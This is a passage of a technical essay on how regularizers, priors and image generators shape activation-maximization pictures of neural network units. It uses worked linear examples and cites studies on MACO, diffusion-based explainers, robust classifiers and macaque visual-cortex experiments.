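| Gaussian prior with correlated inputs | (2.1, 1.7, 2.0) | 8.6 |

The L2 ball returns the rescaled weights. The box pushes every input to its limit, which makes x₂ look as important as x₁. The L1 ball leaves only the input with the largest weight nonzero, which hides the other two.

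The Gaussian prior in the table gives each input a variance of 1 and the first two a correlation of 0.9. If C is the covariance matrix, the search maximizes w·x − ½xᵀC⁻¹x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = Cw = (3 − 0.9, 2.7 − 1, 2) = (2.1, 1.7, 2.0).

Here x₂ is bright, although brightening it lowers the activation. Under the prior, an image with a bright x₁ and a dark x₂ is very improbable. Given x₁ = 2.1, the prior predicts x₂ = 1.89, and the unit's negative weight lowers this only to 1.7. Setting x₂ to mid-grey would raise the activation from 8.6 to 10.3 but also raise the penalty from 4.3 to 13.6. Someone who saw only the picture would probably conclude that brightening x₂ raises the activation.

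### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers face the same problem when they interpret linear decoders, which estimate a mental state from a weighted sum of recording channels. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a decoder's weights, called its *filter*, from its *pattern*, which is how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel.

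In the simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large even though the second channel contains none of the signal. In another example, only channel 1 differs between two experimental conditions, but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The weight on channel 2 cancels noise that the channels share, which raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the condition from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92.

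For a decoder with one output, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the data times the weights. In the second example, this gives

(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0),

which correctly shows that channel 2 carries no information about the condition. Researchers still use this conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

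The formula for the pattern, Cw, also gives the best input under a Gaussian prior. If the prior has the same covariance as natural inputs, activation maximization on a linear unit returns the pattern, while constraining the input to an L2 ball returns the filter. The filter gives the change in activation when one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. The pattern describes how each pixel tends to vary with the activation across natural inputs. Haufe and colleagues recommend the pattern for a surgeon who needs to know where in the brain a signal occurs, but someone who wants to know what a network computes often needs the filter. The two have the same shape for every unit only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is not true of photographs because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

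### Penalties on intensity

The L2 ball, the L1 ball and the box belong to one family. If we limit the sum of |xᵢ|^p for some p above 1, the best input for a linear unit has

xᵢ proportional to sign(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)).

With p = 2, the picture is the filter. As p grows, the pixels become more equal in strength. At p = 6, x₂ in the example is 80 percent as strong as x₁. As p falls towards 1, the pixel with the largest weight dominates.

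Yosinski and colleagues mostly worked with processing steps instead of penalties. After each gradient step, their program applies an operation r to the image:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

One regularizing operation shrinks every pixel by a fixed percentage, which acts like an L2 penalty and helps prevent a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another sets a pixel to zero if its value is small compared with the others. A more elaborate version estimates each pixel's contribution to the activation by multiplying its value by its gradient, then sets the pixels that contribute least to zero. Yosinski and colleagues note that such an operation need not be the gradient of any penalty, so we may not be able to translate it into a prior.

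Some regularizers set pixels to zero to show the main object without clutter. But when a program deletes, say, the weakest half of the pixels, the resulting blank background isn't evidence that the unit ignores backgrounds.

### Total variation

As a prior, total variation favours images with large flat areas. It penalises gradual and sharp transitions equally, because going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it takes one step or ten. If we square the differences instead, one sharp step adds 1, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total, so edges turn into ramps.

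Both penalties are large for fine texture. For example, suppose two linear units look at the same row of 100 pixels, each limited to values from −1 to 1. The "stripe" unit has weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and the "edge" unit has weights of −1 on the left half and 1 on the right half. Without a penalty, each unit's best image gives an activation of 100.

With total variation, the only best images for the stripe unit are uniform ones for any λ above 1, and these give an activation of zero. For the edge unit, a sharp edge remains the best image until λ reaches 50. A researcher who used λ = 2 for both would get a blank picture for the stripe unit and a clear edge for the edge unit, although the units respond equally strongly to the patterns they detect.

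### Blurring the image or the gradient

Blurring the image has a different effect from blurring only the gradient. We can see this by using a Fourier transform to split the image into waves, with low frequencies for coarse shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. A blur multiplies each wave by a factor m, which is near 1 for low frequencies and near 0 for high ones.

If we blur the image after every step, the blur also acts on everything that earlier steps added. If we blur only the gradient, it acts on each addition once. For a linear unit with equal weight on a coarse and a fine wave, 100 steps from a grey image give these strengths, in units of a single unblurred step:

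| | Coarse wave, m = 0.99 | Fine wave, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 100 | 100 |
| Blur the gradient | 99 | 50 |
| Blur the image | 63 | 1 |

*Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) describes this difference and treats blurring the image as a convenient way to penalize squared differences between neighbouring pixels. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring equivalently as an L2 penalty that depends on frequency. It also notes that such methods discourage real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, only partly solves this.

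Baust and colleagues propose a gentler filter based on Sobolev gradients. An ordinary gradient is the direction of steepest ascent when we measure the size of a change by its squared pixel values. For a Sobolev gradient, the measure also includes how rough the change is. The program computes the Sobolev gradient by multiplying each wave of frequency k in the ordinary gradient by 1/(1 + γk²), where γ sets the amount of smoothing. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²k²/2) instead. If γ = σ²/2, the two filters have nearly the same effect on coarse waves. Where γk² = 5, however, the Sobolev filter keeps 17 percent of the wave and the Gaussian blur keeps 0.7 percent.

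On the "king crab" output of VGG19, the Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian blur. Filtering only the gradient produced only fine details, while filtering the image produced both coarse and fine ones. The pictures with coarse details also showed people in the background holding the crab, as some of the training photographs do. Where the filter was applied therefore affected whether a viewer could notice that the network may associate king crabs with people.

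No filter was best for every network. In a related test, Baust and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 photographs from one network's activations and measured how often another network classified the reconstructions correctly. For reconstructions from VGG19, the rate was 44 percent with total variation and 14 percent with filtering of both the image and the gradient. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, it was 6 percent with total variation and 10 percent with the double filter.

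### Jitter and other random transformations

Many programs shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Over many steps, such a search maximizes

ā(x) = the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ.

The picture is therefore optimized for the averaged unit ā, not the original unit a. We could write the averaging as a penalty, R(x) = a(x) − ā(x), but this penalty depends on the unit, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed prior over images.

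For a linear unit, averaging the response over shifts is the same as blurring the filter. If we shift the stripe unit's input by 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability, the positive and negative weights cancel, and fine stripes no longer raise the average response. The energy model of a complex cell responds almost equally to stripes in any position, so jitter barely affects its picture. Jitter thus removes only the detail whose exact position affects the unit's response. A unit that responds only to a thin line in one exact place can therefore appear to prefer something coarser.

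If the transformed images all satisfy the original constraints, the maximum of ā can't exceed the maximum of a, and in practice it can be much lower. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Removing the random transformations from an established method raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4, but it also made the pictures less like photographs of the same class, according to a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images.

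### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

The established method in that experiment represents the image by its Fourier waves and boosts the coarse ones. Fel and colleagues found that its pictures for a vision transformer still had far more fine detail than photographs. Their alternative is MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over the ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

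x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into an image, r contains the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. It removes the need to choose a penalty weight λ, but the method still uses random crops and added noise.

For a linear unit, we can calculate what the constraint does. If the filter's wave at frequency k has magnitude |Wₖ| and phase θₖ, the activation is proportional to

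Σ rₖ |Wₖ| cos(φₖ − θₖ).

The sum is largest when each φₖ equals θₖ, so the picture takes its phases from the unit and its magnitudes from ImageNet. Two units whose filters have the same phases produce the same picture, even if one responds mostly to coarse shapes and the other mostly to fine texture. If a unit does not respond to a frequency, the wave at that frequency keeps its starting phase and still appears at full strength.

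MACO's constraint on magnitudes does not guarantee a natural image, although some descriptions of the method say it does. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to visualize neurons before describing them in words, states that the method ensures the image "remains within the natural image distribution". But random phases combined with natural magnitudes produce cloudy noise. MACO also excludes some real photographs, such as those of a clear sky, which have less fine detail than the average, and those of gravel, which have more.

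Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to show that a network relies on a spurious feature. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) adapted MACO to start from a chosen photograph and keep its magnitudes. The results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those from the ordinary Fourier method, and the paper suggests that the constraint is too tight for this use.

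Some evidence suggests that the constraint helps people despite its bias. Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would excite a class output more. Participants who had seen MACO pictures of that output did significantly better than those who had seen pictures from the older Fourier method. The older pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

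### Regularization that appears in no formula

Two searches can have the same objective and still embody different assumptions, because the optimizer also favours some images. Suppose we maximize a linear unit with no penalty, starting from a grey image, and multiply every gradient by a fixed matrix P, called a preconditioner. After n steps of size η, the image is

x = nηPw.

If P equals the covariance matrix C, this is the same picture that a Gaussian prior gives, except possibly for its contrast. With the weights from the earlier example, x₂ is again bright even though it inhibits the unit. Yet the stated objective is only a(x) and doesn't mention a prior.

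A Fourier parametrization introduces a preconditioner. The program stores a coefficient zₖ for each wave and multiplies it by a scale sₖ to build the image. By the chain rule, the gradient for zₖ contains a factor of sₖ, and building the image multiplies by sₖ again. A gradient step therefore changes the wave's amplitude by ηsₖ²wₖ, where η is the step size and wₖ is the gradient with respect to that amplitude. If sₖ = 1/k, a wave with 10 times the frequency grows 100 times more slowly for the same wₖ.

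*Feature Visualization* recommends scaling the waves so that the stored coefficients of natural images have equal energy at every frequency, and removing the correlations between colours. This makes P approximately the covariance matrix of natural images. A few plain gradient steps on a linear unit then produce roughly the unit's pattern, as Haufe and colleagues define the term. In practice the guide uses Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each coefficient separately, so the correspondence is looser.

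The number of steps also affects the picture. If we add the penalty (λ/2)‖x‖², the final answer is w/λ whatever the preconditioner P, but the waves approach it at different speeds. Suppose ηλ = 0.01, and P is 1 for a coarse wave and 0.01 for a fine one. After 100 steps, the coarse wave has reached 63 percent of its final strength and the fine wave 1 percent. After 100,000 steps, both have reached more than 99.9 percent. Stopping early therefore gives something close to the pattern, while running to convergence gives the filter.

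*Feature Visualization* does not settle whether its preconditioner only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. In the linear example, the answer depends on when the search stops. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps, and the guide reports that results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the searches hadn't converged.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why damping fine detail helps so much. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters to compensate, which would exaggerate fine detail in its gradient. If so, some of the noise in an unregularized picture reflects a real sensitivity to detail that is usually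 faint in photographs.

Parts of the starting image can also remain in the result. For a linear unit without a penalty or preconditioner, n steps from the starting image x₀ give x₀ + nηw, so anything in x₀ that doesn't affect the unit stays unchanged. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their amplified starting images so that the search would settle at a nearby maximum that people can interpret.

### How strong should a regularizer be?

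*Feature Visualization* places the options on a scale from unregularized search, which tends to produce adversarial examples, to choosing among real photographs. It argues that optimization can separate what causes a unit to respond from what only occurs alongside it, and that strong regularizers put this advantage at risk. Weak regularizers avoid misleading correlations but produce pictures that are less like the inputs the network receives in use.

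The three-input example supports this argument. The L2 ball correctly shows that x₂ should be dark, while the correlated Gaussian prior makes x₂ bright because it is usually bright when x₁ is. But simple constraints also influence the picture, since the box and the L1 ball use no knowledge of natural images and still give very different impressions of how much x₂ matters.

In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it re-expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before a viewer sees and interprets the picture. That state may not correspond to any human concept. Offert therefore suggests representing internal states with many images rather than single ones.

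Offert is right that interpretation begins before the viewer sees anything. Even the L2 ball assumes that a given change counts the same in every pixel. But showing many images only helps if they don't all share the same bias. Twenty restarts with the Gaussian prior from the example would all make x₂ bright. Across the four assumptions, x₁ is always positive but x₂ changes sign, so a viewer comparing images made under each one could see which part of the picture depends on the assumption.

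Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of regularizer settings and selected four that complemented each other. For the "gorilla" output, some of the pictures emphasize coarse shapes, some fine detail and some only sparse outlines. They recommend looking at all four together. But they chose the settings by eye, so all four favour pictures that people can recognize.

### Recipes in current use

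Most of these techniques are still in use, but papers differ in how much of the method they report. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) visualizes networks that route each part of an image through different modules. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) visualizes sparse-autoencoder features before editing a network's weights. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) visualizes directions in activation space meant to represent concepts such as "car".

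| Work | Main regularizers | How it reports the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Total variation, gradient smoothing, frequency filtering, random transformations, limits on unusual values | Table of final values for both kinds of unit |
| *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* | Fourier parametrization, random transformations and noise, penalty on pixel differences | Nearly everything, including the optimizer and 2,048 steps |
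| Flovik | Squared L2 norm, total variation, random transformations | Sizes of padding and jitter; symbols for the penalty weights and the ranges of rotation and scaling |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | Random transformations, including rotation, scaling and cropping | The defaults of a named software library |

Papers use the name "total variation" for different penalties, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which bias a paper's pictures have. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use absolute differences, as above. Flovik takes the square root of the sum of the squared vertical and horizontal differences at each pixel. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* uses a sum of squared differences, which favours ramps over edges.

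Regularizer settings can also affect a paper's conclusions. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared ordinary channels with sparse-autoencoder features and attributed any difference in the pictures' interpretability to the autoencoder. But they tuned the regularizers by eye, separately for channels and features. They used total variation and gradient smoothing for the channels but not for the features, which instead got a penalty that keeps the mean and spread of the optimized values close to those of a standard normal distribution. Separate tuning is a reasonable way to compare the best pictures each kind of unit can produce, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder.

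They also found that stronger random transformations and this penalty on the mean and spread turned one feature's muddy texture into a clean, cable-like structure. They suggest that the regularizers helped the search escape a poor local maximum. Alternatively, the regularizers themselves may have favoured clean structures. The dataset images that activate the feature most are consistent with a cable, which supports their interpretation of the feature but doesn't establish why the picture changed.

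Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal settings by using the same defaults for all their directions. They compared directions from ordinary classifiers with directions trained to match the outlines of objects. The classifier directions produced more background, such as water around boats and roads under cars. The shared settings could still exaggerate this difference, but a similar contrast appeared without any image regularizer, in the photographs that best matched the "car" directions.

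## What changes when the prior is a trained image model?

Penalties on contrast or roughness control an image only locally, so a picture can satisfy them and still scatter pieces of an object across the canvas. A generator makes a much stronger assumption. It is a trained network G that turns a short vector, the latent code h, into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels and maximizes

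a(G(h)) − R(h),

where R now penalizes codes instead of images.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is Jᵀ∇a, where J contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. A small gradient step of size η in the code changes the image by about ηJJᵀ∇a, so the generator works like a preconditioner that varies with the image. It makes pixels change together, such as those in an eye, whereas an ordinary pixel search would adjust each one separately.

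### What a generator can't draw

The images that G can produce form its *range*. If the input that most excites a unit lies outside this range, the search cannot return it. A Gaussian prior is less restrictive, because a strong enough response from the unit can outweigh the prior's penalty.

Suppose a generator draws images of three pixels, but the first two are always equal. We limit the norm of the image to 1 and search for the best input to three linear units:

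| Weights | Best input without the generator | Best input with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 2) | (0.80, −0.27, 0.53), activation 3.74 | (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), activation 2.45 |
| (1, 1, 2) | (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), activation 2.45 | (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), activation 2.45 |
| (−1, 3, 2) | (−0.27, 0.80, 0.53), activation 3.74 | (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), activation 2.45 |

With the generator, activation maximization gives the same picture and the same activation for all three units. The units respond identically to every image the generator can produce, so running more searches or using a better optimizer would not reveal a difference between them. As with the correlated Gaussian prior, the first unit's picture has a bright second pixel even though that pixel inhibits the unit.

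A generator affects each of Hadamard's conditions. Since G and a are continuous, a maximizer exists if the code stays within a closed and bounded set. Limiting only the pixels no longer guarantees a maximizer, because many generators end in a function such as tanh, which never reaches its upper limit, so a larger code may always increase the activation slightly.

A generator can make the best image unique if it cannot produce the other images that would excite the unit equally. If it can produce stripes in only one phase, a complex cell will appear to prefer that phase. The best code may still not be unique, because many codes can produce the same image. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) describes a generator with a 4,096-dimensional code, in which about 500 dimensions capture nearly all the variation in its images. Because generators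 are nonlinear, even a linear unit can have several local peaks in code space.

The picture becomes more stable against some changes to the weights and may become less stable against others. In the three-pixel example, adding 0.5 to the first weight and subtracting 0.5 from the second never changes the picture, because the generator can't produce that difference. But a small change in the generator's input code may turn a dog into a car, and if retraining shifts the best code slightly in that direction, the picture changes completely.

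### Deep generator networks

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) made this kind of search popular. Its generator had learned to invert CaffeNet, reconstructing a photograph from the 4,096 activations the photograph causes in layer fc6. The generator was trained to match the photograph's pixels and its features in a network, and to produce images that a second network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, would classify as real.

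To visualize a unit, they searched for a code with a high activation and a small norm, and kept each entry between zero and a limit based on its values for real photographs. They describe this clipping as a primitive prior on codes and say it improved the pictures substantially. The clipping also guarantees that a maximizer exists. They tried random values for the penalty weight, the learning rate and the number of steps, and kept those that produced the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was, so a recognizable picture isn't evidence that the unit responds strongly to it.

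Some failures of the method can easily be mistaken for facts about the network. The generator rendered the faces of people and animals badly, so a smeared face doesn't mean that the unit is insensitive to facial detail. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, which the generator was trained to invert, and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different architectures. This may be because the generator works better for networks similar to CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. In either case, the blurrier pictures for ResNet don't show that its learned features are less sharp.

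### Whole peppers and scattered parts

Pixel searches for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output often produce several scattered pieces of pepper, while generator searches tend to produce whole objects. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local cues such as shiny green skin. They note that the search may cause the scattering, since adding another local cue is an easy way to raise the activation.

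A simple example shows why we can't answer the question from either picture. Suppose an image has room for nine pieces of pepper. A unit's activation is the number of pieces, plus a bonus b if the image contains only four pieces that form a whole pepper. Unit A has b = 3, so it is sensitive to shape, while unit B has b = 0 and responds only to the number of pieces.

| | Unit A, b = 3 | Unit B, b = 0 |
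|---|---|---|
| Nine scattered pieces | 9 | 9 |
| One whole pepper, made of four pieces | 7 | 4 |
| The same four pieces, shuffled | 4 | 4 |

A successful pixel search returns nine scattered pieces for both units, which wrongly suggests that A ignores shape. A generator that can produce only single whole peppers returns a whole pepper for both, which wrongly suggests that B requires the pepper to be intact. To tell the units apart, we have to shuffle the pieces of the whole pepper and see whether the activation falls.

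Real generators can affect the resulting image in the same way. In the 2016 study, Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators that inverted other layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave much more coherent objects. They suggest that each entry of a convolutional code controls only a small part of the image, so the search has to adjust the parts without information about the overall layout. The network under study was the same each time, so the difference came from the generator and the search.

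They nevertheless concluded that CaffeNet captures a lot of global structure. As a control, they trained a new network on 2,000 classes. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained the same kinds of photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. The same generator produced cut-up objects for the cut-up classes and often coherent ones for the ordinary classes. Two more networks, trained on photographs with swapped colour channels or added blur, gave similar results.

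This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force every picture to show a whole, naturally coloured object, but weaker evidence about the original CaffeNet. The control network was trained to tell whole goldfish from cut-up goldfish, which encouraged it to learn how the parts fit together, whereas CaffeNet never had to make that distinction. The generator may also fill in whatever layout is most common in photographs when a unit's activation doesn't depend on layout.

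Backgrounds raise the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesized for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator was trained on photographs of mowers on grass, so it might add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

A generated picture is more informative when it lacks something the generator would normally include. The survey describes a search for images that make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", which produced branches and trees but no birds. This suggested that the network could report a bird when none was present. To test this, the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph of one on a branch, and the network still reported a bird.

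### Writing the code as a prompt

Newer methods use diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, usually guided by a text prompt. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) replace the prompt's words with vectors, which need not correspond to any real word, and adjust them by gradient ascent. They use no explicit penalty and rely on the diffusion model to keep the images realistic.

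The same prompt produces a different image for each sample of starting noise. A prompt optimized with fixed noise worked only for that noise, so the search draws new noise at every step and maximizes the average activation. This is a different problem from finding the image with the highest activation. Suppose one prompt always gives an activation of 10, while another gives 30 one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6. The first prompt scores higher, even though the second sometimes produces an image with three times the activation.

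For one classifier's "padlock" output, the method produced a pattern of wood with no padlock. The diffusion model used as the prior can presumably draw padlocks, so it probably isn't the reason the padlock is missing. The picture is fairly good evidence that wood alone can activate the output. It doesn't rule out that padlocks activate the output too, for example when one is on a metal gate.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, and the search adjusts a vector that influences its word choices. The number of possible prompts is finite (900 million with 30,000 words and two blanks), so a best one must exist. But the gradient reaching the vector was often too weak to be useful, so the researchers added a second objective that favours the words with the best average record so far.

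In one study, 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs on which heatmaps marked the parts that mattered to a classifier. They preferred DEXTER for conceptual similarity, such as meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour. We would expect this if words are good at specifying a kind of scene but poor at specifying an exact curve or texture.

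Pennisi and colleagues criticize older generators for limiting the search to images like those they were trained on. Searching over prompts is also limiting, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each prompt produces a distribution of images, but the ideal distribution for a unit may be one that no prompt produces. They measure the difference between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they are identical. They prove that, for a given average activation, a search over prompts must diverge further from natural images than an unrestricted search, by at least the divergence between the ideal distribution and the closest one that any prompt can produce.

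One study compared methods on 100 sparse features from DINOv3, a vision network. Four human raters judged how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. DiffExplainer scored 1.95, and energy-guided diffusion, which steers the removal of noise with the feature's own gradient, scored 2.92. Average activations were similar, at 15.3 and 16.2. DiffExplainer's prompts found images that activated the features, but raters often couldn't see what the images had in common.

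In another test, Zhou and colleagues rewarded images both for exciting a feature and for matching a fixed text description. As they raised the text score from 4 to 41, the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the images' content changed greatly. A high activation therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature, and not the text, determined what an image shows. *DiG-IN* (2023) starts with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object whose images excite the neuron most, and then optimizes the neuron's activation directly.

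### Putting the assumption into the classifier

Adversarial training builds an assumption about images into the network under study. During training, a program slightly alters each photograph to make the classifier mislabel it, and the classifier learns to label the altered version correctly. Classifiers trained this way are called robust. The padlock example used a robust ResNet-50.

Suppose a linear classifier separates classes A and B using two pixels. The first pixel is 1 for A and −1 for B. The second is a faint detail, 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The score for the correct class is w₁ + 0.1w₂, so ordinary training gives both pixels positive weights. If pixels can range from −1 to 1, the input that maximizes A's score is (1, 1), where the faint detail is ten times stronger than in any training example.

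Now let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.2. The worst-case score is

(1 − 0.2)w₁ + (0.1 − 0.2)w₂ = 0.8w₁ − 0.1w₂.

The second pixel now lowers the score, so adversarial training sets w₂ to zero. Gradient ascent then leaves that pixel at its starting value. A similar effect helps explain why activation maximization on robust image classifiers tends to produce recognizable pictures even with little or no image penalty.

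The picture fairly describes the robust classifier, but not an ordinary one, which may rely on the faint detail. Visualizing a robust classifier therefore isn't enough to explain an ordinary one. The result also depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can change each pixel by only 0.05, the worst-case score is 0.95w₁ + 0.05w₂, and the faint detail reappears.

### One neuron, two generators

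Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once on the same site in a macaque's visual cortex, each with a different image generator. A site was usually a small group of neurons recorded by one electrode, but sometimes a single neuron. One generator, DeePSim, is the fc6 generator from the 2016 study, and its images tend to look like textures. The other, BigGAN, produces realistic images of objects. Half of its 256-number code controls the object's category, and the rest controls details such as size and angle.

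BigGAN's images are statistically much closer to photographs, but DeePSim is more flexible. In a test of how well each generator could reproduce random photographs, DeePSim did far better, while BigGAN tended to generate objects whatever the target was.

In each session, the researchers mixed the images from both searches and showed each one for a tenth of a second. The activation being maximized was the site's average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. An evolutionary algorithm used these rates to choose new codes separately for each generator. The researchers kept 154 paired sessions from two monkeys and counted a search as successful if firing rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds.

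| Brain area | Sessions | DeePSim (textures) succeeded | BigGAN (objects) succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| V4, an intermediate area | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT, a later area involved in recognizing objects | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

BigGAN's first images usually evoked more firing than DeePSim's, so firing had less room to rise. But final firing rates were also higher for DeePSim's textures in V1 and V4, and didn't differ significantly between the two generators in PIT. A researcher with only BigGAN would have failed at all ten V1 sites and might have concluded that those sites had no clear preference.

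At one PIT site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two kinds of image evoked firing rates that did not differ significantly. A researcher using only BigGAN would naturally have concluded that the site responds to birds or animals, and one using only DeePSim that it responds to curved brown surfaces. Both images contain a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in the BigGAN image. At another site, one image showed a dark round object and the other a patchwork of colours, but both had an orange-red spot in the same place.

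Wang and Ponce considered that a site might respond to several unrelated things, or to a local motif that both generators can draw. They favour the second explanation and looked for evidence of it across all sessions, using a neural network's features to compare images. The average similarity was 0.414 between the two images from the same site and 0.397 between images from different sites. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.009) but small. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a pair from the same site is more similar than a pair from different sites only about 56 percent of the time. The test also treats 23,562 mismatched pairs as independent, although they reuse the same 154 pairs of images.

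We would expect a small difference if the two images share only a small region, since the measure compares whole images. To look for local similarity, the researchers estimated which features in each part of an image predicted firing. These estimates had a median correlation of 0.13 between the two searches at the same site, compared with 0.004 between different sites. This supports the idea of shared motifs, but the correlation is weak. Neither result rules out the possibility that some sites respond to unrelated things. A direct test would be to show the curved edge without the bird, and the bird without the curved edge.

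Although average firing was equal, texture images evoked stronger responses in PIT from 50 to 90 milliseconds, and object images evoked stronger ones from about 110 milliseconds on. Whether textures or objects have the advantage can therefore depend on which window's firing rate is used as the unit, even for the same neurons.

The researchers repeated the comparison on artificial networks. DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, including the class outputs, so BigGAN's realistic objects are often not the images that activate a class output most strongly. In a robust ResNet-50, the gap between the two generators was smaller in the last layers than in earlier ones.

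Changing the generator while keeping the unit fixed is also a useful general test of a prior's influence. But this experiment can't show which property of the generators mattered, because they differ in architecture, training and code as well as in the images they produce.

### The case for strong priors

A strong prior makes the optimized images look more like photographs, which has two advantages. Image classifiers are trained and used on photographs, so their responses to noise may be a poor guide to how they behave in use. People also need to recognize what an image shows before they can name it.

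A generator also makes the search practical in experiments on animals. An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values, while a DeePSim code has 4,096. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used 40 images per generation for at most 250 generations, or about 10,000 images, which is very few for a search over individual pixels with noisy responses.

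Forty-six experiments on the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys used the DeePSim generator to make synthetic images. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic images drew the stronger response in 24 of these. At one site where natural images did better, the best photographs showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown. Their advantage over the synthetic images was only 3.7 percent of the site's maximum response.

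Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic images could predict responses to new photographs. For sites in three monkeys, they chose photographs whose fc6 features were close to those of the synthetic image, far from them or in between. The closest photographs evoked the strongest responses. A generated image can therefore help predict a neuron's responses even if it isn't the global maximizer.

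These results support searching with a trained generator, but they don't show that images should look realistic, since the winning images were far from lifelike. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), this generator can produce a wider range of images than an ordinary one because codes from regions that training never reached can yield images unlike any object. BigGAN, whose images are more realistic, failed in V1.

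Using DeePSim alone, Ponce and colleagues concluded that the neurons usually produced "intact objects", not just disconnected parts. In the later experiment with two generators, the emphasis shifted to local motifs. Both descriptions can be true, since a motif may itself be a complicated arrangement of shapes and colours. But the first experiment couldn't show which parts of an image would still appear with a different generator.

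Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, chose not to use a natural-image prior. They trained networks to predict fMRI activity in four regions of the human brain, then optimized images, starting from noise, for individual voxels, the small volumes in which fMRI measures activity. They accepted that the images might be hard to recognize, because they thought a prior could make them less faithful to the model.

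Recognizable forms still appeared. For each region, the study shows images for five randomly chosen voxels, with three starting points per voxel. Images for the fusiform face area contain overlapping circles that resemble faces, those for a word-selective region resemble letters, and those for a region involved in spatial navigation resemble windows. No generator could have added these forms. However, the resemblance is a human judgment, and the study describes the images' effect on the model, not on people's brains.

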